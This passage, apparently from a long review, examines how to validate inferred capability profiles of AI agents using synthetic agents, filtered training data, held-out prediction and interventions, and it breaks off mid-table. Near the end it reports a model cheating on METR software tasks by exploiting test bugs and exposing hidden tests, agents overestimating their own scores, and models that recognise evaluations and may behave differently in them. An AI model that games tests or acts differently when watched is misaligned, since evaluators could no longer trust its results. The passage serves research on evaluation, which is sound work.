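Blinding also mattered when Team B interpreted the numbers, because someone who knew the answer could easily have found support for it in most of these profiles. For example, Team B concluded that agent 2 was passing half its tasks at random, based on its low abilities, high standard deviations and 50% success rate.

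The side biases show what can happen without that knowledge. Team B reported slight biases for agents 5, 9, 11 and 16, but Team A's rules give none of them a bias. Every estimate was within about one standard deviation of zero, so they could easily have been noise. For agent 5, Team B reported a bias to the right although the estimate pointed slightly to the left. Burden and colleagues say that a layout that correctly identifies one weakness doesn't add a second, imaginary one. Agents 9 and 11 are exceptions, although the fault lies more with the interpretation than with the layout. A rule fixed in advance, such as reporting a bias only if its 95% interval excludes zero, would have avoided these mistakes.

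Despite the blinding, the teams were not fully independent, because they were co-authors who both knew the battery and the abilities and biases it was meant to test. Many of Team A's rules therefore use the same features as Team B's layout, such as lava, ramps, and the size or side of the reward. This shared knowledge partly explains why 13 of the 30 agents use only features from that layout. People who had never seen the battery might have invented stranger agents, and the error for all 30 could then have been larger.

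In a stricter version of the experiment, outsiders would write the agents. Team B would have to commit to its layout and its rules for interpreting the numbers before seeing any results, and a third group that didn't know which profile belonged to which agent could judge the matches. The experiment should also include many more imitators, each with a different strategy, since two agents using the same strategy can't show how often a method would be fooled.

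Outsiders who only wrote rules would still have to work out in advance which tasks each strategy passes, as Team A did for the last-seen strategy by reasoning about the arena. But an agent that moves through the arena can succeed or fail for reasons that neither its makers nor the analysts thought of.

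## Trained agents whose limits are known

In both recovery experiments, a formula or a list of rules decided whether a synthetic agent passed. An agent that moves through an arena, or a language model that writes its own answers, produces behaviour that nobody specified in advance. But training doesn't let anyone set capabilities the way a simulation does. For example, the contest entrants that Burden and colleagues profiled acted in the arena, but nobody knew their true capabilities. A useful test subject has to produce its own behaviour and have at least one property that someone has fixed and can verify.

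### Agents without memory

The simplest candidate needs no training. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), which describes the software behind the arena tasks, supplies agents that act at random, "heuristic" agents that follow hand-written rules, and reinforcement-learning agents, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested all three types on 4,202 tasks and had 30 children aged four to seven play 51 of them.

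The heuristic agent heads for any reward it can see, turns away from lava, and steers around a wall when it is stationary or facing one. Its program does not store where a reward was, so anyone who reads the rules can verify that the agent lacks object permanence.

The table gives the percentage of tasks passed. Dreamer 3 and PPO 5, named after their learning algorithms, are two of the ten trained agents in the study.

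| Tasks | Random | Heuristic | Dreamer 3 | PPO 5 | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 34 | 99 | 18 | 5 | 99 |
| Cup, controls | 13 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 47 |
| Cup, object permanence | 7 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| Grid, controls | 9 | 58 | 70 | 5 | 71 |
| Grid, object permanence | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 69 |
| Chick, controls | 7 | 68 | 41 | 1 | 71 |
| Chick, object permanence | 3 | 49 | 21 | 0 | 68 |

The heuristic agent does badly, as expected, on the cup and grid tasks that require object permanence. But it passes 49% of the chick tasks that supposedly require it, probably because steering around a wall sometimes brings the reward into view. If so, the agent would be a demanding test for a measurement layout, which would have to place the agent's object permanence at the bottom of the scale and account for the 49% some other way. The study doesn't run this test because it compares pass rates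 and doesn't infer profiles.

The rules also don't specify the agent's other capabilities, such as navigation. Few people could have predicted from the program that the agent would pass 99% of the basic tasks but only 42% of the cup controls, where the reward stays visible. The agent is also very different from any deployed system, because it follows a few fixed rules that work only in this arena.

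A reinforcement-learning agent is somewhat closer to a deployed AI system, because its behaviour comes from training. Its designers can still rule out memory through the architecture, which determines how information flows through the network. If the network chooses each action from the current camera image alone and carries nothing over to the next step, training cannot teach it to store where a reward went. An engineer can verify this in the code, and can also test it by showing the network the same image after two different histories. The action probabilities should be identical in both cases.

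An agent that has already turned towards the reward can keep going in that direction after a wall hides it, without needing to remember where the reward is. The chick tasks reduce this problem by freezing the agent while the reward rolls away.

An agent's architecture can rule out a capability but can't guarantee one. The Dreamer-v3 algorithm predicts future states from a sequence of past ones, so an agent that uses it could in principle keep track of a hidden reward. The study's evidence on whether the agent learned to do so comes from test results. Dreamer 3 trained on all the basic and control tasks, then passed 70% of the grid controls and 6% of the grid tasks that hide the reward, which does look like a lack of object permanence. PPO 5 had the same training plus 300 object-permanence tasks and failed nearly everything, including the basic tasks, so its zero scores are almost no evidence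 about object permanence in particular. Neither agent has a known true value to check an inference against.

### Language models with gaps in their training data

Developers can leave a subject out of a language model's training text, although nobody knows how to design an architecture that can't learn that one subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, left out biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of 6,178, about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

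The filter caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch in a labelled test set. The researchers therefore know that most, but not necessarily all, of the relevant text was missing.

The filtered model answered 35% of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly, compared with 43% for a model trained on everything and 25% for guessing. In a second version of the test, the researchers scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered model then got 24%, roughly chance, and the unfiltered one got 36%. Shortcuts may explain the difference between the two versions. In the original question set, always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained. Filtering hardly changed average scores on general benchmarks (56.1%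 without it and 55.5% with it).

The gap is also limited to the model's stored knowledge. The filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so anyone testing such a model has to make sure the test items don't supply the missing knowledge.

Even a perfect filter on the training data wouldn't guarantee that a model lacks an ability. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next move in chess games. They trained some of these models only on games without a single check (an attack on the king that the player must respond to). They replayed the training games through a chess program and found no checks, so they knew exactly what the data lacked.

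They then showed the models the first check from each of about 1,500 new games, where the player in check had at least two legal replies. In 65% to 68% of games, the legal reply the models ranked highest was the one the human had played. For models trained on ordinary games, the figure was 68% to 71%.

That comparison slightly overstates the models' ability, because it considers only legal replies and so doesn't test whether they can distinguish legal replies from illegal ones. A harder test used pairs of positions in which the same two moves swap legality. The smallest model ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 65% of pairs and the largest in 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for ordinary models. A model that ignored the board would score zero, so these models had learned much of the rule from games in which it never came up. Part of the reason seems to be that a player may not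 expose the king in other positions either.

In other cases, the ability was almost entirely missing. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in which a digit marks where a ring closes. A model that had not been trained to predict those digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. The effect of leaving out data depends on what a model can learn from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts, which appear in few documents.

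These models work much like deployed ones, but O'Brien and colleagues' were small, handled only text, and weren't separately trained to follow instructions. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from training data and found that filtering had more effect on larger models. For their largest model, filtering slowed progress on medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the same filter would leave the same weakness in a bigger model.

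### Language models playing a part

Instructing an existing model to behave like someone with a set profile takes far fewer resources than training one. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* used test-takers of this kind. In one respect they are the most realistic agents described here, because their answers come from the same sort of model that companies deploy. Unfortunately, the evaluator knows for certain only what the model was instructed to do.

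*Calibrating the Instrument* (Degli Esposti, 2026) measured how well a model keeps to such a role, using attitudes rather than capabilities. DeepSeek's chat model played 120 residents of an invented Italian town, each with a score from 1 to 10 for trust in the municipality. The model saw a personal profile and a background story of about 100 words that was meant to convey the score, but never the score itself. It then had to say, in character, how much it trusted the municipality to manage the water network.

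The answers correlated with the hidden scores at 0.89 to 0.91, depending on the randomness setting. For a second attitude, how adequate the residents found their information, the correlation was 0.76 at one setting, below the 0.80 threshold Degli Esposti had chosen in advance.

The correlation for trust is less impressive than it looks. Forty residents had scores of 1 to 3, forty had 4 to 6 and forty had 7 to 10, and their average answers were 2.6, 5.3 and 7.1. If the scores were spread evenly within each group, giving every resident the group's average answer would produce a correlation of about 0.93. So the model clearly distinguished the three groups, but there is little evidence that it can play an 8 differently from a 9. It also understated the differences between the groups, whose actual scores would average about 2, 5 and 8.5 if spread evenly.

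I would expect capabilities to be harder to act out than attitudes.

A model can't role-play someone with a better memory than its own, and when it role-plays someone with a worse memory, its real memory may still show on some test items. Models trained to withhold an ability are similarly doubtful test subjects, because the ability may still be there and a little further training can bring it back.

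### Absence and level

The properties that researchers could verify by construction are all absences. The heuristic agent has no stored past, and the chess games contain no checks. An absence like this is enough to show that an agent lacks a capability that depends on the missing element. Showing that an agent's memory is at level 3 would require evidence of how much the agent can do with its memory, measured on the same scale as the demands in the battery.

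Programmers can come fairly close to building agents with known limits. They could give the heuristic agent a memory that erases the reward's position after five seconds, or feed a learning agent the last 20 images instead of one. Burden and colleagues' layout measures the demand on memory by how long the reward stays hidden, so either limit would be easy to compare with an inferred level. The learning agent's limit is only an upper bound, though, because the agent may never learn to use all 20 images.

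For language models, Marosi and Antal came closest by varying the dose of training. They left every chess move in the text but trained the model to predict only a fraction f of the replies to check. They then compared models that were equally good at predicting all other moves. The odds of a legal reply followed a simple rule:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Suppose a fully trained model gives legal replies a 90% chance (odds of 9) and a model without this training gives them a 50% chance (odds of 1). With a tenth of the training, the odds should be 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, or a 64% chance.

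Across 15 small chess models, predictions based on this rule had a typical error of 0.039 on the log-odds scale, which would change a 50% chance by only one percentage point. For six skills in other domains, the errors ranged from 0.26 to 1.7, the largest of which would turn 50% into 85%. Even in chess, the rule needs two endpoints measured by tests, and it predicts a chance of success rather than a level of demand. The dose is more useful for ranking models. A model trained on 30% of the replies should have more of the skill than an otherwise similar model trained on 3%, and there would be good reason to doubt an inference that repeatedly ranked them the other way round.

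### When the true value is also an inference

Suppose a researcher labels a trained agent's memory as weak because it failed a memory test. If a measurement model later infers weak memory too, this shows only that two behavioural tests agree. PPO 5 failed everything, so it would have received the same label. The supposed true value is an estimate, and it may be wrong for the same reason as the estimate it is meant to check.

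When simulated agents don't respond as expected, it is hard to know whether to correct the agents or the expectation. Degli Esposti showed simulated residents messages about the water network, and one meant as mildly good news lowered their trust by half a point. After rereading it, Degli Esposti noticed that it promised nothing definite, decided that its label was wrong, moved it down in the expected order and added a rewritten version. At the same randomness setting, the rank correlation between the expected and observed orders then rose from 0.60 to 1.00. The explanation is plausible, but a fault in the simulated residents could also have caused the drop in trust. The revised order was no longer an independent standard, because the results had influenced it.

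Researchers can verify an agent's limits from how it was built, or at least with evidence other than a test score. Reading the program is enough for the heuristic agent. Replaying a language model's training data shows what the model never saw, but researchers still have to establish what it failed to learn.

Further training can help distinguish a model that lacks some knowledge from one that has it but doesn't show it. A little training should bring back knowledge the model still has, whereas a model that never had it must learn it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology, and the models were substantially resistant to learning it over 10,000 steps. When the researchers had instead suppressed the knowledge after training, the models regained it quickly, even from text unrelated to biology.

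Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had never learned to answer check with models that had learned it and then lost it. Both groups started with the same test score, so the score alone could not distinguish them, but the first group needed 5 to 20 times as much training as the second to acquire the skill. The researchers also continued training without any lessons in answering check. Some of the models that had lost the skill recovered most of it within 12 steps, while those that had never learned it barely changed.

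However, a model can learn a skill quickly without having had it before. By the end of their training, the chess models that had never learned to answer check could learn to do so with at most 7.5% of the training a new model needed, because they had learned so much from the rest of the game. To interpret relearning speed, an evaluator needs a comparison model of similar size and general ability that is known never to have learned the skill.

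## Testing the inference on real systems

An evaluator usually can't verify any limit of a deployed system from its code or training data, so there is no known true profile to compare with the inferred one. The evaluator can still test whether the inferred profile predicts results that the inference didn't use, and whether it changes in the expected way when someone alters the system.

### Held-out results and the Brier score

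The simplest test is to hide some of the results, infer the profile from the rest, and forecast the hidden ones. The Brier score measures how good the forecasts are. For N hidden items, with a forecast probability p_i and an outcome o_i for each (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), it is:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ(p_i − o_i)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent passes an easy item and fails a hard one. If the profile gave chances of passing of 0.9 and 0.3, its score is (0.01 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.05. Someone who knows only that the agent passes half of all items would forecast 0.5 for both and score 0.25. If the profile had swapped the two chances, it would score (0.49 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.65, so a confident but wrong profile can score worse than a forecast of the average.

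Burden and colleagues also split the score into two parts, calibration and refinement. To calculate them, the analyst sorts the items into groups with the same forecast. If group k has n_k items, a forecast of p_k and an actual pass rate of r_k, then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(p_k − r_k)² + (1/N) Σ n_k r_k(1 − r_k)

The first term is the calibration error, which is zero if the agent passes 70% of the items with a forecast of 0.7, and likewise for every other forecast value. The second term is small if the forecasts separate the items the agent passes from those it fails. Suppose the agent passes 90% of the easy half of a battery and 10% of the hard half. Forecasting 0.5 for every item scores 0.25, while forecasting 0.9 for the easy items and 0.1 for the hard ones scores 0.09, even though both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

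### The Animal-AI contest entrants

Burden and colleagues ran this test on 68 entrants to the Animal-AI Olympics. They held out a random 20% of the 69 tasks, inferred each entrant's profile from the remaining tasks, and forecast its results on the held-out ones. Each split had only about 14 held-out results per entrant, so they repeated the procedure 15 times and averaged the Brier scores.

For entrants with success rates between 0.2 and 0.7, the profiles predicted results better than the average score did. Burden and colleagues note that there is variability to explain in this range. If an entrant passes a share s of its tasks, forecasting s every time gives a Brier score of about s(1 − s), which is 0.25 for an entrant that passes half of them but only 0.01 for one that passes 99%.

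This is good evidence that the profiles contain information the average lacks, but it is weaker than one would expect from the number of entrants. Of the 33 entrants in that range, 11 have the same success rate (26%) and almost identical profiles. They may be near copies of one agent. If so, the method's success with all 11 counts for little more than one success.

The held-out tasks were probably not very new either. The task numbering suggests 23 sets of three variants. If so, with a random split, each held-out task has about a 97% chance of having at least one other variant from its set among the remaining tasks.

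The average score is also a weak baseline, because it gives every task the same forecast. A stronger baseline would be an ordinary regression on the reward's size, distance and position, with no capabilities in it. If the regression predicted results as well as the capability profile does, the profile's predictions wouldn't support the claim that the agents have those capabilities.

The comparison favours the average in one respect, though. The average is well calibrated only because the held-out tasks have the same mix of difficulty as the rest. Burden and colleagues expect that removing the easy tasks would ruin the average's calibration but hardly affect the profile's.

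### New kinds of task

Zhou and colleagues tested predictors on tasks unlike those used to build them. They ran 15 language models on ADeLe, their battery of demand-rated items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict from an item's ratings whether the model would pass. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's wording: a random forest given a numerical summary of the words, and a small Llama model trained further on the full text.

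They tested each predictor on a random tenth of the items at a time, then on whole tasks and finally whole benchmarks that it hadn't been trained on. They measured discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of passing to an item the model passed than to one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and actual pass rates after sorting the forecasts into bands.

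| Predictor's input | Measure | Random items | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Summary of the words | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Full text (Llama) | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Demand ratings | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Summary of the words | Calibration error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Full text (Llama) | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

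These are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. On new tasks, the demand ratings only slightly outperform Llama in AUROC. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, calls this lead marginal and points to the clearer advantage in calibration. On new benchmarks, the lead is larger on both measures. Training the demand-based predictor also takes only four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on one graphics processor for Llama.

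Still, an AUROC of 0.75 means the predictor puts one in four such pairs in the wrong order. The drop was largest for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on random items to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues blame the drop on gaps in the battery, which has few extremely hard items and doesn't cover many combinations of demands. They expect better coverage to restore the accuracy they found on random items. That is plausible, but the drop could also mean the ratings miss something that makes the new benchmarks hard.

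These figures don't test the capability profiles. The random forest learns directly from the ratings and the model's results, and doesn't use the inferred abilities. It could learn that a model passes items with low and high demands but fails those in between. Tešić and colleagues point out that such a pattern doesn't fit how capabilities usually work. One of the random forest's 19 inputs measures how hard the answer is to guess, which isn't a demand. The results therefore show that the ratings are informative, which a profile needs, but not that the formula for turning them into a profile is right.

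Zhou and colleagues compare one model's profile with its scores on benchmarks outside the battery. They put DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B at 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. Typical items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demand only 2, 1 and 0 on these three abilities, while those in OlymMATH Hard demand around 4 and sometimes 5. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. The profile correctly predicts a higher score on GSM8K, but so would almost any measure of difficulty. Publishing a forecast for each item before testing the model, and then calculating the forecasts' Brier score, would have been a sharper test.

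The evidence on social abilities comes from a contest in Melting Pot, a suite of simulated environments that call for cooperation, competition or deception. Twenty-three teams entered, and the organisers tested their agents on 51 scenarios held back from the teams, each combining an environment with a set of pre-programmed co-players. Tešić and colleagues inferred profiles of cooperative abilities from the scores and compared predictions based on these profiles with those of black-box predictors.

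Tešić and colleagues report that the profiles predict performance well within the Melting Pot suite, but this doesn't show how well they would predict it in other kinds of social situations. The profiles also don't match the ranking, since some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities, while the top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that didn't require cooperation. The organisers reported that the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular environments, which supports this interpretation with evidence about how the agent was built. However, that evidence concerns only one entry, and Tešić and colleagues cite the organisers' report, so theirs wasn't a blind prediction.

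### Posterior predictive checks

An evaluator can also look for patterns in the real results that the profile fails to reproduce. This is called a posterior predictive check:

1. Draw a profile from the posterior.
2. Simulate an agent with that profile on every item.
3. Calculate some feature of the simulated results, such as the number of passes on the hardest items.
4. Repeat many times and see whether the real value lies well outside the simulated range.

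This can catch a model that underpredicts an agent's performance, as with Trrrr, the winner of the Animal-AI Olympics. Burden and colleagues calculate the chance of seeing a reward as the logistic function of the agent's visual ability minus the demand set by the reward's size. Ability and demand both range from 0 to 1.9, so even an agent with the highest possible ability would have only an 87% chance of seeing the largest reward and a 50% chance of seeing the smallest. Trrrr passed 68 of 69 tasks. Even if every reward were as large and as close as possible, a simulated agent with Trrrr's average inferred profile would pass about 60 on average and reach 68 in fewer than one in a thousand runs.

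The published formula can't predict near-certain success, however capable the agent is. If Burden and colleagues' code uses that formula, this may be why the profiles didn't predict the most successful entrants' results better than the average score did. A steeper curve would solve the problem.

Their object-permanence layout seems to have the same flaw. For the synthetic agent that passes everything, the profile's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.022, the same as forecasting about 85% on every task. The memory formula is a likelier cause than the uninformative prior, which Burden and colleagues blame. The agent's inferred memory is 4.8 and the reward stays hidden for up to 4 seconds, so the formula gives even this agent only a 69% chance of remembering the longest-hidden rewards. Burden and colleagues say the prior never lets the analysis rule out failure completely, but an analyst who started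 with a uniform prior over the pass rate would forecast 99.8% after 500 straight passes.

Burden and colleagues looked by eye for patterns the inference had missed. They plotted entrants' success rates on a grid, with the reward's size on one axis and its distance on the other. One entrant, y.yang, passed 70% of the tasks, and its failures ran along a diagonal. Nothing in the layout would produce that pattern, and the inferred noise level was 0.22. Burden and colleagues say a bit of noise can explain a few anomalies in an agent that mostly succeeds.

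Noise may explain the number of failures, but it doesn't easily explain why they form a line. Another entrant, 41Animals, also failed along a diagonal. Burden and colleagues suggest that it is biased to one side, but their estimate of the bias is 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.91, so it could easily be zero. But people readily see patterns in small samples. Simulating each entrant a thousand times would show how often random failures line up like this.

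Passing a posterior predictive check is weak evidence for the profile because the analyst fitted the profile to the same results. The evidence is weakest when the inferred noise is high. The entrant daydayup has a noise level of 0.48, so nearly half of each forecast comes from a constant that does not depend on the task, and many different patterns of failure would look compatible with its profile.

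### Changing one thing

Unlike the tests so far, an intervention test changes one thing about the system and checks whether only the matching capability changes. For example, an evaluator could limit how much earlier text a language model can see and then infer its profile again. Episodic memory should fall, but language and social cognition shouldn't. If memory fell from 4 to 2, the chance of passing a level-3 item that demands only memory should drop from 73% to 27%.

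O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored lower on the biology that had been filtered out, and their scores hardly changed elsewhere, which is the kind of result to look for. But the researchers compared test scores and didn't infer capability profiles, so their experiment doesn't show whether a profile would have identified the right weakness.

Zhou and colleagues compare the profiles of different models. Knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning abilities are higher in models that use a chain of thought. These results are encouraging, because one would expect more parameters to help a model store facts and intermediate steps to help it reason. However, the models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size or chain of thought. The chain-of-thought models were also better at understanding other minds, which Zhou and colleagues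 call perhaps surprising. Reasoning may really help with this, or the ratings may understate how much reasoning the social items require.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that reducing DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B's quantitative reasoning from 4.5 to 3 would marginally affect its results on GSM8K, while reducing it to 1 would affect them greatly. If quantitative reasoning were all that mattered, the simple logistic formula would put the chance of passing an item of demand 2 at 92% at level 4.5, 73% at level 3 and 27% at level 1. The first drop is larger than the marginal effect they predict, so an experiment that measured the size of the effects as well as their order could show whether the curve has the right slope.

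The main difficulty is changing only one thing. Shortening a language model's context might also remove the instructions, which would lower its performance on every item. The evaluator should keep the instructions and use questions that fit into the shorter context, so that only earlier information is lost. In the Animal-AI arena, blurring the camera image should lower an agent's visual ability, but its navigation may also get worse if it steers by sight. A drop in both could mean either that the inference failed to separate the two abilities or that the blur reduced both.

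A second difficulty is that profiles vary by chance. The evaluator should test the unchanged system twice to see how much its profile varies, and also make a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the instructions. The real change should be applied in several steps where possible. If the evaluator cuts the text the model can see from 32,000 words to 8,000 and then to 2,000, the model's inferred memory should fall each time, and two successive drops are less likely to be chance than one.

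Intervention tests can reveal errors that prediction tests miss. If the inference can't separate memory from planning on a particular battery, it may still forecast held-out results well. But after testers cut the system's context, it will probably lower both estimates, although only the memory estimate should have changed.

### When prediction is enough

Some pairs of profiles, such as memory 4 with planning 2 and memory 2 with planning 4, can give the same forecasts on a battery whose items all demand both abilities. Holding out some items can't show which profile is right, because both have the same Brier score on any subset of the battery. On a new item that demands only memory, at level 3, the first profile predicts a 73% chance of success and the second 27%.

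The ADeLe results also show that predictive accuracy reveals little about which capabilities matter. Zhou and colleagues report that the six most useful of their 19 ratings predict about as well as all 19. A predictor that does well on familiar items can also fail on new ones. For GPT-4o, the predictor that used a summary of the words had an AUROC of 0.85 on random items but 0.40, worse than guessing, on new benchmarks.

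Poor predictions don't prove a profile wrong either. If an agent passes each item at random with a probability of 0.5, no forecast can have an expected Brier score better than 0.25. Even a profile that predicts less accurately than the agent's average score may be right. Among Burden and colleagues' synthetic agents, this happened with the two that imitate object permanence, but also with the one that passes everything and the one that passes 90% of tasks at random. An evaluator who saw only the Brier scores couldn't have told which agents had been misjudged.

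One could reply that some decisions require only prediction. Zhou and colleagues suggest sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or refusing questions that a model will probably get wrong. Neither use requires knowing why a model fails. They recommend a trained predictor over a direct comparison of the profile with an item's demands because the predictor forecasts better. Prunty and colleagues likewise argue that a less capable system with systematic failures is more deployable than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably, since people can plan for failures they foresee.

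This reply is right as long as the new questions resemble the old ones and someone keeps comparing the forecasts with the results. It doesn't cover decisions that depend on the cause of a failure. If a company adds a memory tool because the profile shows weak memory, but the real weakness is planning, the tool won't help, even if the earlier forecasts were accurate. An evaluator who concludes from a profile that a system lacks a dangerous capability faces the same problem, because that conclusion has to hold on untested tasks, where two profiles that have predicted equally well so far may give different forecasts.

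## From a tested model to a deployed system

Suppose a capability profile is right, and the tested model really has the levels of memory, planning and language that the analyst inferred. An organisation still can't conclude from the profile that the model will do a particular job well. It would also need five premises:

1. The deployed system has the same capabilities as the tested model.
2. The job makes only the kinds and levels of demand that the battery covered.
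3. The system behaves in use as it behaved in the tests.
4. The tests counted as a success what users would count as a success.
5. The organisation knows how much of each capability the job requires.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to doubt all five, at least for some systems.

### Tools, memory and computing power

Prunty and colleagues profiled six models on their own. A deployed system usually wraps the model in a scaffold, software that gives it instructions, stores information for it and lets it use tools such as a web browser. Prunty and colleagues point out that a scaffold can supply a capability the model lacks. For example, a program that tracks objects replaces object permanence in the model. A tool that lists the available actions makes it less important for the model to recognise what things can be used for.

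In their measurement model, the effect can be large. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated levels for language (5.03) and object permanence (0.27) and an intercept of 0, the chance of success on an item that demands level 2 of both is 26%. If a tracking program removes the need for object permanence, only the language margin counts and the chance rises to 95%. An organisation that looked only at the profile might reject a system that would do the job with such a program.

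A scaffold can also add demands, because the model has to choose the right tool and notice when it has failed. *DeployBench* (2026) tested whether five models could get published research software running on a fresh machine. Their success rates ranged from 7.8% to 51.0%. All five used the same scaffold, and the paper warns against generalising the scores to other scaffolds. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own before the software worked. A scaffold that tested the software before letting the agent stop might have prevented some of these failures without changing the model.

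The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A company that allows less computing power per task than the evaluators did may therefore end up with a less capable system. A user who allows more might get more out of the model than the evaluators did, which is a concern if they were testing for a dangerous capability.

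The obvious solution is to test the whole system with the tools, instructions and spending limits it will have in use. This works only if the battery includes tasks that can be done with those tools. The resulting profile describes that system, so adding a new tool could make the profile out of date.

### Work outside the battery

Prunty and colleagues' battery consists mostly of text questions and offers little opportunity to use tools. The researchers acknowledge that it under-represents long-term planning, interactive tool use and the perception of anything other than text. Current systems seem to be weakest and to differ most in these areas, so the real differences between them may be larger than the profiles suggest. The battery also has no items at level 5, so it can't show how systems perform on the most demanding work.

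A battery assembled from existing benchmarks has the same gaps they do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared agent benchmarks with classifications of human work and found that the benchmarks concentrate on different areas from those where most labour and economic value lie.

Long jobs are a problem even if every step resembles an item in the battery. If a job has 20 steps and the system has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it finishes without a mistake only 36% of the time. A system that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better, while one that builds on them may do worse. The battery measures neither tendency well, because most of its items require only one answer.

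Good results on familiar cases may also not predict results on similar new ones. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), agents work on long engineering tasks and can try out their solutions on example cases, but the score depends on hidden cases. Of the models scored this way, the three strongest averaged 64 on the examples and 48 on the hidden cases. In one task, turning drawings into computer models of objects, Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt the examples exactly but did not do the same for similar hidden cases.

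The agents expected their scores to drop by 5.5 points on average, about a third of the actual drop. On some tasks they forecast hidden scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. An organisation shouldn't rely on a system's own assessment of whether it can handle a new kind of work. A good capability profile might have predicted the drop, since it takes the demands of new cases into account, but *OWE-Bench* doesn't test this.

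An evaluator could check a battery's coverage by rating a sample of the organisation's real tasks with the same rubrics. Prunty and colleagues agree that this would be the most direct approach, but consider it rarely feasible. Employees would have to rate a huge variety of tasks, or a language model would need a dataset of such tasks to rate, which most jobs don't have.

### Behaviour under test

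A model that recognises a test may take more care than usual or hide what it can do. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of tests that check whether models behave as intended.

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model whether a transcript comes from an evaluation or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does this with 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It separates chats from coding sessions, which is sensible because coding sessions make up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the evaluations. A model that labeled every coding session real and every chat an evaluation would be right 62% of the time.

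Models also sometimes remark that they seem to be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam did so in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. As the report notes, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

To get around this, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trains linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from the internal activity of six models whether each model is in a test. The best probe for every model had an AUROC above 0.7. However, the paper checks the probes on 100 examples from one collection of real chats and 100 from one benchmark, so they may have detected differences in subject or style between the two sources rather than the models' awareness of being tested.

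Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real usage. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how this works:

1. Take recent conversations between users and an older model, and remove identifying information.
2. Delete the older model's last reply and have the new model write one instead.
3. Search the new replies for undesired behaviour and count how often it occurs.
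4. After the release, compare these rates with the rates in real use.

OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and almost 100% of those from traditional evaluations such as the programming benchmark SWE-Bench.

Models may well recognise the published benchmarks in Prunty and colleagues' battery, and the researchers didn't test whether this affects the profiles. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it. For example, a model may recognise that a programming puzzle comes from a benchmark without solving it any better.

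Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's tools would act on live systems. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses. It gave this model the original record of the session, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some outside sources. OpenAI then tested whether a classifier could tell simulated sessions from real ones. The simulated sessions passed for real 49.5% of the time with this extra information and 11.6% without it, where 50% would mean the classifier did no better than chance.

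These simulations measure how often a model misbehaves, for instance by lying about its use of tools. A capability profile requires a record of successes and failures, and real conversations rarely come with correct answers to check the replies against. To build a profile from these conversations, someone would have to grade the replies as well as rate the demands of each request.

### What counts as a success

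METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the same behaviour can lead to very different estimates of capability (METR, 2026). It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task ruled out. On some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

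| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
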